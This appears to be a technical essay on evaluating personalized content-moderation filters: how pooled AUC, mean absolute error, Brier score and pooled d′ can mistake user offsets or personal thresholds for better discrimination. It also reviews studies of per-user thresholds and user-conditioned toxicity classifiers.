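A filter can raise its pooled AUC just by learning how often each user flags texts. Suppose it ignores the texts and gives everything a score of 0.25 for the lenient user and 0.75 for the strict user, the shares that they call harmful. Its per-user AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. But it correctly ranks all nine pairs that set the strict user's harmful text against the lenient user's benign one, ties the six within-user pairs, and misranks only the one that remains. With ties counted as half, its pooled AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. Any model that receives a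 user's identity or past labels can learn flag rates in this way.

Medical statisticians have studied the same effect in tests whose readings vary with something other than disease. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, simulate a marker that reads higher at one study center than at another but separates patients from healthy people equally well at both. When half the people at each center are ill, the pooled ROC curve lies below the curve the two centers share. When 36% are ill at the center with lower readings and 83% at the center with higher readings, the pooled curve lies above the shared one.

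Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, trace the distortion in pooled ROC curves to the common threshold. Each point on a pooled curve applies one threshold to every group, so the pooled curve is not an average of the groups' curves. If the disease is also more common in some groups than in others, the pooled curve partly reflects how well group membership itself predicts the disease. In one of their simulations, the test's AUC works out to 0.72 among people with the same value of a covariate, such as age, that shifts the readings. The pooled AUC is 0.70 if the sick and the healthy have the same age distribution, 0.91 if the sick are older and so have higher readings, and 0.38, which is worse than chance, if the sick are younger.

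In a harm filter, the user's strictness takes the place of age. A strict user calls more texts harmful and only the mildest texts, which have low scores, benign. With a shared filter's scores, this pushes pooled AUC below per-user AUC, as in the third simulation. Offsets that raise strict users' scores can push pooled AUC above per-user AUC, as in the second simulation. Pooled AUC may therefore be too low before personalization and too high after it, so comparing the two may overstate the gain in discrimination.

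### Mean absolute error and the Brier score

When users rate harm on a scale, a common metric is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted rating and the user's own. Suppose a filter predicts ratings of 10, 30, 50 and 70 for four texts, and the user rates them 30, 50, 70 and 90. The mean absolute error is 20. Adding 20 to every prediction reduces the error to 0, although the filter already had the texts in the right order.

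Mean absolute error can also hide a complete lack of discrimination. A filter that predicts 60 for every text misses this user's ratings by 30, 10, 10 and 30, so its mean absolute error is 20, the same as the original filter's. A rank correlation computed within each user's ratings would distinguish the two filters because, like per-user AUC, it depends only on how the texts are ordered.

Squared errors behave in the same way, but they have the advantage of splitting into meaningful parts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a text is harmful and the user's label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. Lower is better. For a filter that uses a limited set of scores,

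Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − rₖ)² − Σ wₖ(rₖ − r)² + r(1 − r)

Here wₖ is the share of texts with the score pₖ, rₖ is the share of those texts that the user calls harmful, and r is the share of all texts that the user calls harmful. The first term is the calibration error, which is zero when rₖ equals pₖ at every score. For instance, the user would call 30% of the texts with a score of 0.3 harmful. The second term is resolution, which is larger when rₖ varies more from one score to another. The third term depends only on the user's labels, so no filter can change it.

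Suppose a user calls 60% of texts harmful. A shared filter gives half of the texts a score of 0.2, and the user calls 40% of these harmful. It gives the other half a score of 0.6, and the user calls 80% of those harmful. The table compares this filter with three others: the same filter plus an offset, a filter that uses only the user's flag rate, and a filter that splits the texts more like the user does.

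| Filter | Scores | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Shared, plus 0.2 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Flag rate only | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Better ordering | 0.3, 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The offset improves the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20, entirely through calibration. The last filter improves it to 0.15, through resolution. By Brier score alone, the shared filter and the flag-rate filter are equally good, although only one of them distinguishes between texts.

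Resolution is close to discrimination but not identical to it. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, points out that the Brier score does not divide into the sensitivity and bias of signal detection theory. If the shared filter swapped its two scores, so that the more harmful half of the texts got the lower score, its AUC would fall to 0.29 and its calibration error would rise, but its resolution would stay at 0.04. Resolution also shares AUC's weakness when a developer pools users. The filter that scores every text 0.25 for a lenient user and 0.75 for a strict one has zero resolution on either user's labels alone, but 0.0625 on both users' labels together.

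### Pooled hits and false alarms

If a filter outputs only decisions, its developer has to compute d′ from hits and false alarms. Adding these up over all users before computing d′ usually makes it too low if the users' thresholds differ.

Suppose the filter has a d′ of 2.0 for each of two users, but its threshold is too low for one (c = −1) and too high for the other (c = 1). For the first user, H is 0.98 and F is 0.50. For the second, H is 0.50 and F is 0.02. If both users have the same numbers of harmful and benign texts, the pooled rates are 0.74 and 0.26, which give a d′ of only 1.28. Both users' points lie on the same ROC curve, and the pooled point is halfway between them. It falls below the curve because the curve bows upward.

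Moving each user's threshold to that user's midpoint would give both users a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16. The pooled d′ would then rise from 1.28 to 2.0, although neither user's d′ had changed. An evaluator who used pooled d′ to separate threshold changes from better discrimination would therefore still confuse the two.

Pooling can also overstate d′. If 80% of the first user's texts are harmful and 20% of the second's are, the pooled hit rate comes mostly from the first user and the pooled false alarm rate mostly from the second. With the original thresholds, pooled d′ is then 2.37, higher than the true value for either user.

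Stanislaw and Todorov accept pooling data only across people with similar biases and sensitivity. Pooling that ignores differences between participants or items underestimates sensitivity however large the sample, as Rouder and Lu show for memory tests in *An introduction to Bayesian hierarchical models*. Averaging each user's d′ avoids this problem when users have labeled many texts, but Hautus (1997), in *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data*, found in simulations that pooling is less biased when each person contributes few trials.

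Pooling can also distort the shape of the ROC curve. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* gives the example of two people who judge whether arguments are valid, one with a discriminability of 1 and the other with a discriminability of 3. Valid and invalid arguments have equal spread for each person, but in the combined data the estimated spread for valid arguments is 1.32 times that for invalid ones. A developer who checked the equal-spread assumption behind d′ on pooled data might reject it even though it holds for every user.

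When the equal-variance assumption fails, even one user's d′ changes with the threshold. Suppose benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while harmful scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.67. A threshold of 0.5 gives a hit rate of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31, for a d′ of 1.4. A threshold of 2 gives a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, for a d′ of 2.0. Raising the threshold appears to improve discrimination by over 40%, although the ranking is the same.

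Spreads this unequal occur in language models, at least outside harm filtering. Cacioli treated three models as detectors of their own correct answers to factual questions, using the probability a model assigned to its answer as the score. Scores for correct and wrong answers had unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. For the two models trained to follow instructions, the slopes of the ROC curves suggest that scores were roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times as spread out for correct answers as for wrong ones. On one set of trivia questions, a version of d′ that allows for unequal spread was 1.97 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.39 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Cacioli concludes that the Mistral model discriminates better, but the AUC from the same trials was higher for Llama, at 0.77 against 0.71. Cacioli also warns that the Mistral d′ estimate depends heavily on how one groups the scores into bins.

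The next table shows the effects of two equivalent changes to a filter. In the middle column, each user gets a personal threshold and the scores are unchanged. In the last column, each user gets a score offset and the threshold is unchanged.

| Metric | Personal thresholds | User offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy | Can improve | Can improve |
| d′ from pooled hits and false alarms | Can improve | Can improve |
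| Mean absolute error, Brier score | No change | Can improve |
| Pooled AUC | No change | Can improve |
| Average of users' own d′ | No change if spreads are equal | No change if spreads are equal |
| Per-user AUC | No change | No change |

### Per-user AUC in recommender systems

In *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2017) report that models with a better pooled AUC in testing did worse in production on Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. They attributed this to AUC not treating different users and ad positions differently. For example, people who never click add only negatives to the pool, which can lower AUC however well the model ranks ads for everyone else.

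Their remedy, Group AUC, computes AUC separately for each combination of user and ad position, then averages the results, weighted by the number of impressions or clicks. Later work uses simpler versions. *Decoupled Multimodal Fusion for User Interest Modeling in Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2025) groups by user alone and describes Group AUC as more relevant to online performance than AUC. *SAILRec* (2026) reports global AUC as a measure of discrimination over all samples and per-user AUC as a measure of personalized ranking.

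How users are weighted can change the average AUC. If a filter has an AUC of 0.90 for a user with 100 labels and 0.60 for a user with 10, weighting by number of labels gives 0.87, while the plain average, which *SAILRec* uses, gives 0.75. The plain average better describes how the filter does for a typical user, though a few users with very few labels can make it unstable.

Software libraries also use the name "AUC" for different metrics. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) finds that two libraries, OpenRec and DL RS Evaluation, use it for per-user AUC. A third, Elliot, is meant to compute pooled AUC, but it calculates terms for each user separately and averages them, which gives yet another value. A published AUC therefore means little unless the reader knows which labels it compares with which.

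Per-user AUC also has a gap: it can't be computed for a user who flags everything or nothing, because that user has no pair of a harmful and a benign text to compare. Zhu and colleagues therefore drop such users. In an online shop, this excludes people who never click. In a harm filter, it excludes people who need only a personal threshold, such as those in the study of harassing tweets who wanted every tweet removed or none.

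### Subgroup AUC in toxicity classifiers

Researchers studying toxicity classifiers found the same problem in groups of texts. Classifiers tend to associate the names of frequently attacked groups, such as "gay" and "muslim", with toxicity, so a harmless comment that mentions one can get a higher score than a toxic comment that doesn't. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, observe that a classifier may separate toxic from harmless comments well within each group even when no single threshold works for all groups.

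Borkan and colleagues compute three AUCs for each group instead of one AUC over all comments. Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the group. A second AUC compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't, and it falls when the group's scores are too high. A third compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't, and it falls when the group's scores are too low. Each AUC takes all of its toxic examples, all of its harmless examples, or both from the group, so an error that affects the group can't be hidden by a large number of other comments.

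The same three AUCs also work when the groups are users. For the strict user in the two-user example, the AUC within the user's own labels is 1.0. The second AUC is also 1.0, because the lenient user's harmful text scores higher than the strict user's benign one. The third AUC compares the strict user's harmful texts with the lenient user's benign ones, and it is only 0.78 (7 of 9 points). This pattern shows that the scores are too low for the strict user, which an offset corrects.

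A shift changes these AUCs only when it is large enough to put some pairs in the wrong order. In the example, any offset between 0.2 and 0.6 brings all three to 1.0. Borkan and colleagues therefore add a measure that compares a group's toxic comments with other toxic comments, to check whether one set tends to score higher. This measure would be less useful when applied to individual users, because a strict user's harmful texts should include milder ones and so have lower shared scores on average.

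### When threshold fit is the right thing to measure

People who use a filter experience its decisions, not its ranking. With the shared threshold of 0.7, the strict user has an AUC of 1.0 but still sees two of the three texts they wanted hidden. How well a deployed filter serves its users should therefore be measured with a metric that improves when the threshold fits better, which per-user AUC does not. Accuracy does, but a metric that weights misses and false alarms as the user does would be better.

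Janes and colleagues object to AUC on similar grounds. They write that AUC has little clinical relevance even when it compares only people from the same group, since nobody asks a doctor to pick which of two people is ill. It also covers the whole ROC curve, when often only the part with few false alarms matters. They prefer to set each group's threshold so that every group has the same false alarm rate, and then report the share of cases the test detects. For a harm filter, this would be the share of harmful texts caught when the filter flags, say, 5% of each user's benign texts. This share is much closer to what users experience than AUC is, and a user offset can't change it.

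Taobao's engineers needed both kinds of measurement. Their system set advertisers' bids partly on the predicted chance that a click would lead to a purchase, and its highest predictions were too high. Zhu and colleagues corrected these with a formula that lowers predictions above a cutoff, typically 0.012, without changing their order. The correction could not improve Group AUC, by the proof above, but it made the bids more accurate.

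Pooled AUC is also useful, for example, when a platform puts texts from all its users into one queue and moderators have time to review only those with the highest scores. Texts that one person finds harmful should then rank above texts that another finds benign, and a user offset that improves this order helps moderators find more texts that the recipients consider harmful. The same offset does not improve filtering for a user whose filter already had the right personal threshold.

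## Fitting a threshold to each user

The simplest way to personalize a harm filter is to score every text with one model and give each user their own threshold. In 2019 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, offered this in a browser extension called Tune. It let users choose a threshold for scores from Perspective API, Jigsaw's free service that rates the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1.

### Personal thresholds on Perspective API scores

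*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) measured how much such thresholds could help. The researchers surveyed 17,280 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each survey, participants read 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan, rated how toxic each one was, and said whether they would want to see it. The final dataset has 107,620 comments with five ratings each. This is about 31 ratings per participant, so some people presumably took the survey more than once.

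The researchers looked for the Perspective threshold that maximized F1 over everyone's labels together, then repeated the search for each participant. Anyone who wanted no comments removed got a threshold of 1.0. In the table below, precision is the share of flags that are correct.

| | Threshold | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.18 to 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Personal | 0.61 (median) | 0.60 (average) | 0.68 (average) |

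Kumar and colleagues reported an 86% improvement in accuracy, which is a relative figure; the absolute gain was 31 percentage points. Accuracy rose for 71.5% of participants. Perspective's scores did not change, so per-user AUC could not have changed either, and the whole gain came from moving thresholds.

The shared threshold was also easy to beat. Only 35% of its flags were right, so for every 100 flags it dropped, a filter would have corrected 65 errors and made 35 new ones. Judging by how many comments the researchers sampled from each band of Perspective scores, thresholds from 0.18 to 0.49 flag between 66% and 91% of the comments. A filter that flagged nothing for any user would therefore have had an accuracy of about 0.57 to 0.64. Personal thresholds are only 4 to 11 percentage points more accurate than that.

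The comments were also not typical of what people see online. Kumar and colleagues chose many with middling or high scores because pilot raters had disagreed most about these. On an ordinary feed, where most comments are harmless, both the shared accuracy and the gain from personal thresholds could be quite different.

The paper defines a positive label as a comment that the participant did want to see, but the results make sense only if it means the opposite. People who wanted everything kept ended up with a threshold of 1.0, whereas the stated definition would have given them 0, which flags everything. The survey question had three answers: "I would never want to see it", "It depends on the context" and "This is fine for me to see". Kumar and colleagues do not explain how they turned the middle answer into a yes or a no, though this choice affects how strict every participant appears.

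### Thresholds that flag everything or nothing

For 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was 0, which flags every comment. A threshold of 1.0 flags practically none. Neither threshold discriminates, because the hit rate and the false alarm rate are both 1 in the first case and both 0 in the second. Every ROC curve passes through these two points, so random scores would work as well for these participants as Perspective's.

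People who wanted nothing removed can have a large effect on the average. Every flag is wrong for them, so their accuracy is roughly 0.09 to 0.34 at the shared threshold. A threshold of 1.0 raises their accuracy to 1. If a fifth of the participants were in this group, they would account for 13 to 18 of the 31 points.

A user's threshold can be 0 either because they wanted every comment removed or because the scores were of little use for them. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that when scores carry no information, flagging everything gives the highest expected F1, however rare the harmful texts are.

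Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 can mean flagging every comment, even when the scores carry some information. Suppose a participant wants 8 of 20 comments removed. One threshold flags 10 comments, 5 of them correctly, which gives an F1 of 0.56 and an accuracy of 0.60. Flagging all 20 raises F1 slightly, to 0.57, but lowers accuracy to 0.40. Choosing thresholds by F1 may be one reason why 28.5% of participants saw no gain in accuracy.

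### Fitting a threshold to 20 labels

Kumar and colleagues don't mention holding out any ratings, so they appear to have tested each personal threshold on the same comments they used to fit it. With so few comments per person, testing this way makes the thresholds look better than they are.

Suppose a user flags 10 of 20 comments and the filter's scores are random. On new comments, half of them harmful, any threshold will be right 50% of the time on average. But the threshold that works best on the original 20 comments will be right on 62% of them, on average. With 200 comments, half of them flagged, that figure falls to 54%.

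Lipton and colleagues call this a "winner's curse" and show that thresholds chosen by F1 are especially prone to it. If a user flags only 2 of 20 comments, random scores have a 10% chance of ranking one of those two first. A threshold that flags only the top comment then has an F1 of 0.67, against 0.18 for flagging everything.

Overfitting may also explain part of the difference between personal thresholds and thresholds for demographic groups. Kumar and colleagues fitted group thresholds by age, religion, politics and four other traits, and report accuracy gains of 0 to 20.6%, though their table also lists a loss of 2.7% for race. Thresholds by age were the most accurate, at 0.44. They conclude that individual experiences and preferences matter more than broad demographics. That is plausible, since traits predict people's judgments of harm only weakly. But a personal threshold is fitted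 to only a few dozen ratings, so chance can raise its measured accuracy more than that of a group threshold, which is fitted to thousands.

A fitted threshold can fail badly when tested on separate data. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted thresholds for several moderation models on 400 validation examples and measured F1 on a separate test set. Their benchmark sorts prompts and responses into five severity levels, and strict, moderate and loose policies each draw the line between safe and unsafe at a different level. The thresholds were fitted to policies rather than people, but the method is the same.

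Fitting a threshold lowered WildGuard's F1 on responses under the moderate policy from 77.54% with its built-in decisions to 54.55%, but raised LlamaGuard3's F1 on prompts under the strict policy from 48.28% to 66.67%. Both fitted scores equal the F1 of a filter that flags everything, since 37.5% of the examples are unsafe under the moderate policy and 50% under the strict one. LlamaGuard3's apparent improvement therefore probably came from flagging every prompt, safe or unsafe.

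### The case for personal thresholds

Personal thresholds need no retraining, and a developer has to store only one number per user. They are also easy to understand, because raising a threshold never hides a comment that was already visible. An interface can show users which comments they would lose at each level. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used such examples in interviews with 24 people about simulated filter settings, and many of the participants found them helpful for understanding what the filter did.

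A threshold can also work without labels if the scores have a clear meaning. Ding and colleagues trained a model, FlexGuard, to give each text a severity score from 0 to 100. With preset thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the three policies, it averaged an F1 of 80.3% on prompts. Fitting the thresholds to the validation examples raised this only to 81.8%. With fitted thresholds, the best of the other models averaged 75.1%, which suggests that personal thresholds will be more useful if developers first improve the shared score.

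Fitting a threshold to each user brings a real gain when users differ mainly in strictness. For example, in the Italian study of comments about immigration, no shared threshold could have suited both the strictest rater and the most lenient one. A user who wants everything hidden, or nothing, is also entitled to that setting, even though it requires no discrimination from the filter.

### The limits of one threshold

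Setting a personal threshold only picks a point on the filter's existing ROC curve for that user. If the filter's d′ for a user is 1, catching 84% of harmful texts means hiding half of the benign ones. This user may have no good setting and may have to choose which errors to tolerate.

Perspective's scores correlated at only 0.39 with the participants' toxicity ratings. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 comments that Perspective had scored as far more toxic than people did, and 82 of them contained profanity that the raters didn't mind. The comment "holy shit, you are perfect!" got a score of 0.83, although none of its five raters found it toxic at all. A political insult that raters found quite toxic got only 0.48, so anyone who raises the threshold enough to see the compliment will also see the insult.

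People notice these ordering mistakes. One person Jhaver and colleagues interviewed moved a toxicity slider, saw one insult disappear while a similar one stayed, and could not see why the filter treated one as worse. The researchers used only comments that raters largely agreed on, so the problem would probably be more common on a real feed.

A slider can make a filter's discrimination worse. Jhaver and colleagues tested one version that hides a random share of the comments classed as toxic, a share that grows with each level. Suppose a filter flags 84% of harmful texts and 16% of benign ones. Hiding a random half of the flagged texts would hide 42% of the harmful texts and 8% of the benign ones. Raising the threshold until the filter flags only 8% of benign texts would still catch about 72% of the harmful ones.

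### Separate sliders for profanity, sexual content and insults

Many filters have a separate slider for each kind of content. Each slider only sets a threshold, but together they can improve discrimination by changing how the filter ranks texts for a user, as in the example of Ana and Ben.

Let s_k(x) be the score of text x in category k, and t_k the user's threshold for that category. The filter flags a text if any of its scores exceeds the corresponding threshold, which is the same as flagging it when

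max over k of [s_k(x) − t_k] > 0

The left-hand side is an overall harm score for this user. Raising every t_k by the same amount lowers the score equally for all texts, so it acts as a user offset and doesn't change the ranking. Raising one threshold more than the others moves texts with that kind of harm down the ranking. Three sliders therefore give one adjustable number that sets the user's strictness and two that affect the ranking.

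Consider a user who doesn't mind swearing but wants to hide sexual remarks and insults.

| Text | Profanity | Sexual content | Insult | User's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delighted swearing | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | benign |
| Profane joke | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | benign |
| Crude advance | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | harmful |
| Politely worded insult | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | harmful |
| Question about sexual health | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | benign |
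| Bad review of a game | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | benign |

If all three thresholds are equal, the filter ranks the texts by their highest score. The two harmful texts then rank third and fourth, below both profane ones, and the AUC for this user is 0.5. A threshold low enough to catch both harmful texts also hides the swearing and the joke.

Suppose the user sets the profanity threshold to 1.0 and the other two to 0.4. The overall scores of the harmful texts become 0.2 and 0.1, and those of the benign texts all fall below zero. The filter flags only the two texts the user wants hidden, and the AUC rises to 1.0, although no category score has changed. The improvement comes from the user telling the filter which kinds of content bother them.

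Two of the people interviewed by Jhaver and colleagues liked category sliders because people tolerate different amounts of each kind of content. The example works neatly, though, because the filter's categories match what the user cares about. In practice, people often disagree about which categories a comment belongs to. Of the comments that all five of Kumar's raters found toxic, only 0.4% received the same category labels from all five. The median agreement on categories, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.10. A user who turns up a slider for threats may therefore find that the classifier labels threats differently than they would.

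Categories also overlap. One interviewee didn't mind name-calling but wanted to avoid misogyny, and asked what would happen to a comment that was both. Under the rule above, the filter applies the stricter slider setting and hides the comment. Another interviewee worried that a filter for body shaming would hide posts that celebrate fat people. If the classifier scored both kinds of post alike, no slider setting could hide one and show the other.

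Fitting more sliders also takes more data. Twenty labels spread over five categories leave about four for each, too few to fit five thresholds reliably. Users can set the sliders by hand instead, but moving them all to the same level changes only the filter's overall strictness.

### Threshold controls in 2026

Moderation services for AI developers offer category thresholds of this kind. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a system that sorts content into four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) and four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). By default it filters content of medium severity or higher, and developers can set other thresholds. According to *Azure Content Safety*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, Microsoft's underlying service gives each category a severity from 0 to 7, which a developer's software can compare with a threshold.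 Microsoft does not let developers filter content that it classifies as safe, so a user could not have everything hidden. Users get personal thresholds only if the developer's product offers them.

Twitch, a video streaming platform, gives streamers similar controls through its AutoMod tool. Twitch lists five levels of filtering, from 0 (none) to 4 (strongest). Technipages describes a main slider for preset levels and separate settings for discrimination, sexual content, hostility and profanity. The separate settings can change the ordering of messages, as described above. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of AutoMod, notes that streamers can also choose to block harmful content aimed at particular identity groups, which divides the categories further.

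A streamer's settings apply to the channel's whole chat, so they fit a community more than a person. Viewers can also turn on their own filters for the same four kinds of content, according to Internet Matters, a British online safety organization. Discord, a chat platform, says communities can switch on ready-made lists of blocked words for insults and slurs, sexual content and severe profanity. A word list produces no score, so it has no threshold to set.

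Research tools go further by letting users create their own categories. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes a system in which users explain what they want to avoid, then answer questions to narrow it down, such as whether a filter for political content should cover all politics or only discussions of civilian casualties. Each filter has its own sensitivity level, which helps determine how the system alters a post for that user. However, the filter still has to recognize the content the user described.

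Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective API's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Personal thresholds fitted to Perspective's scores can't simply be carried over to another classifier, where a score of 0.61 may mean something different.

Those thresholds were never very stable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a way to keep an old version. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that rescored a set of prompts with a later version of the model. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. If the retraining had only shifted all the scores, prompts would have crossed the cutoff in one direction, so it must also have reordered some of them. A user who left the slider alone would have ended up with a more lenient filter.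 A developer who had kept the user's labels could have fitted a new threshold.

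## Models that learn each user's judgments

The labels used to fit a user's threshold can also train a model that takes both a text and a user as input. Such a model could learn that Ana minds profanity and Ben minds mockery of religion, without either of them adjusting a slider. Whether it can depends on where it uses the user input. Some designs can only add a user offset to a shared score, so they rank texts in the same order for everyone. Others can rank texts differently for each user, but they can also learn offsets, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show which they learned.

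### Three ways to put a user into a classifier

Kanclerz, Gruza and colleagues (2022), in *What if Ground Truth is Subjective?*, compared three designs with a baseline that ignores the user. The baseline passes each text through XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that turns the text into a vector of numbers, x. A single linear layer then computes

logit = w·x + b

The weights w and the constant b are the same for everyone, and the logistic function turns the logit into a probability that the text is aggressive.

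The simplest personalized design, HuBi-Formula (the name refers to human bias), adds a number z_u that measures how far user u's past labels deviate from the average labels of the same texts. It joins z_u to the text vector before the linear layer, so that

logit = w·x + v·z_u + b

For any one user, v·z_u is the same for every text, so HuBi-Formula is a shared filter with user offsets and ranks texts in the same order for every user. Training may give it somewhat different weights w from the baseline's, because the offsets account for part of the disagreement between users.

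HuBi-Medium learns a vector of 50 numbers for each user and multiplies it, element by element, with a vector for the text. In simplified form,

logit = Σ wᵢ uᵢ xᵢ + b

Each user now has personal weights, wᵢuᵢ. For example, a text vector might have only two elements, one for profanity and one for religious mockery, with w = (1.2, 0.8) and b = −0.5. The profane joke is (1, 0) and the mockery is (0, 1). If Ana's vector is (1, 0.2), the joke has a logit of 0.70 and the mockery −0.34. If Ben's is (0.2, 1), the joke has a logit of −0.26 and the mockery 0.30. With a cutoff at zero, the model reproduces both users' labels, which no offset could do.

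The same multiplication can also represent a difference in strictness alone. With b at −1, a user with the vector (1, 1) gets logits of 0.2 for the joke and −0.2 for the mockery, so the model flags only the joke. A user with the vector (2, 2) gets 1.4 and 0.6, so the model flags both. The joke ranks above the mockery for both users.

The third design, UserId, adds a special token for the user to the start of the text before the language model processes it. Since the model represents each word based on the tokens around it, the same word can have different effects for different users. UserId can therefore learn offsets, reordering or any mixture of them.

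### Results on Wikipedia comments

Kanclerz and colleagues tested the designs on about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. About 4,000 people had labeled the comments for aggression, averaging 337 each. The models were tested on new comments labeled by people already in the training data. F1 on the aggressive class rose from each design to the next.

| Model | How the user enters | Can reorder texts for one user | F1, aggressive class |
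|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not at all | No | 52.72 |
| HuBi-Formula | Added to the logit | No | 60.54 |
| HuBi-Medium | Multiplied with the text vector | Yes | 65.46 |
| UserId | Read along with the text | Yes | 69.99 |

The offset-only model achieves 7.8 points of UserId's 17.3-point gain over the baseline, or 45%. The other 9.5 points should not be attributed to reordering.

HuBi-Formula probably doesn't capture all the gain available from offsets, because it sets each user's offset by multiplying z_u by the same v for everyone. The vectors in HuBi-Medium can set each user's strictness more freely, and 337 labels are plenty for estimating it, so part of HuBi-Medium's further 4.9 points may come from better offsets. Kanclerz and colleagues could have settled this by testing either a model with a freely fitted offset for each user or the baseline with a fitted threshold for each user,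 but they tested neither.

The baseline's F1 may also be low because of its cutoff. Flagging one more text raises F1 if the text's probability of being harmful, q, is more than half the current F1, because it adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and an expected 2q to the numerator. At an F1 of 0.53, the baseline should therefore flag comments with more than about a 26% chance of being aggressive. Kanclerz and colleagues don't mention tuning the cutoff, which is usually 50% by default. Lowering it for everyone might have closed some of the gap without personalization.

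UserId also had an advantage in training. The researchers trained the language model itself in UserId, but in the other three designs they trained only the layers on top of it, to save computing time. They acknowledge that training the language model would have improved every design. No text-only model was trained this way, so it is impossible to tell how much of UserId's last 4.5 points came from information about the user.

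This matters even more on another of their datasets, Unhealthy Conversations, a set of comments on newspaper opinion articles. The score here is macro F1, the average of the F1 for a label's presence and the F1 for its absence. On the label "healthy", the baseline scored 44.11, about what a model would get by calling every comment healthy, since almost 80% of them are. On the seven other labels, such as "hostile" and "sarcastic", it scored 46 to 48, about what a model would get by never applying them.

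HuBi-Formula improved on these seven scores by at most 0.05 points. The raters may still have differed in strictness. When a model's probabilities are far from the cutoff, an offset can make them more accurate without changing any decisions, so F1 stays the same. UserId scored much higher, between 66 and 74 on the eight labels, most likely because its language model was the only one that had learned the task.

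The researchers also used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where the models predicted each rater's answers to ten questions. The share of variance explained, R², averaged 0.35 for the baseline, 0.38 for HuBi-Formula, 0.41 for HuBi-Medium and 0.49 for UserId. They plotted R² for each user separately, which avoids pooling ratings across users, but an offset can still raise a single user's R² because R² depends on squared errors.

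### Training a language model on rater IDs

A fairer comparison gives the text-only model the same training as the personalized one. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) did this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, on five rating tasks. Two of the tasks concern harm: the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. One version of the model received only the text. The others also received the rater's ID number, the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), or both.

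The rater's ID improved macro F1 on all five tasks, by more than the demographic traits did. Since both versions trained the language model, this gain must come from information about the rater. Adding the traits to the ID made little difference. The traits helped mainly with raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test set, so the model seems to have used the combination as a substitute for an ID.

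It is less clear what the model learned about each rater. Orlikowski and colleagues treated each point on the rating scale as a separate class, so a prediction of 4 is wrong if the rater chose 5. Two people may rank comments identically while one uses ratings from 1 to 5 and the other stays between 2 and 4. A model that knows who is rating can learn these habits and get more ratings exactly right without learning anything about how each person ranks comments.

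The ID also brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the actual spread, mostly for texts on which the raters disagreed. Offsets could produce the same improvement, because raters who differ only in strictness also disagree.

The safety data would allow a much more direct test because 104 raters each judged the same 350 conversations. One could use the text-only model and the ID model to rank the test conversations for each rater, then check which ranking is closer to the rater's own. Orlikowski and colleagues report neither a rank correlation nor a comparison with personal thresholds.

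For raters who weren't in the training data, IDs and traits each gave at most a negligible gain over the text alone. A filter built this way would have to learn each new user's judgments from that user's own labels, so the number of labels this takes matters in practice.

### What a model can learn from 20 labels

Estimating a user's strictness takes few labels. If a user's ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 have a standard deviation of 1.3, the average of 20 ratings has a standard error of about 0.3. But 20 ratings are too few to determine the 50 separate numbers in a HuBi-Medium vector. So when a model improves after a handful of labels, the first explanation to consider is that it has learned the user's strictness.

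In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) predicted individual toxicity ratings from 0 to 4, using data from Kumar and colleagues in which each rater judged 20 comments. For their best model, they used an OpenAI embedding model to turn the text and a description of the rater into a vector, then trained a small neural network on the result. With the text alone, the mean absolute error was 0.75. Adding the rater's other ratings lowered it to 0.66, and adding demographic traits and survey answers as well lowered it to 0.61.

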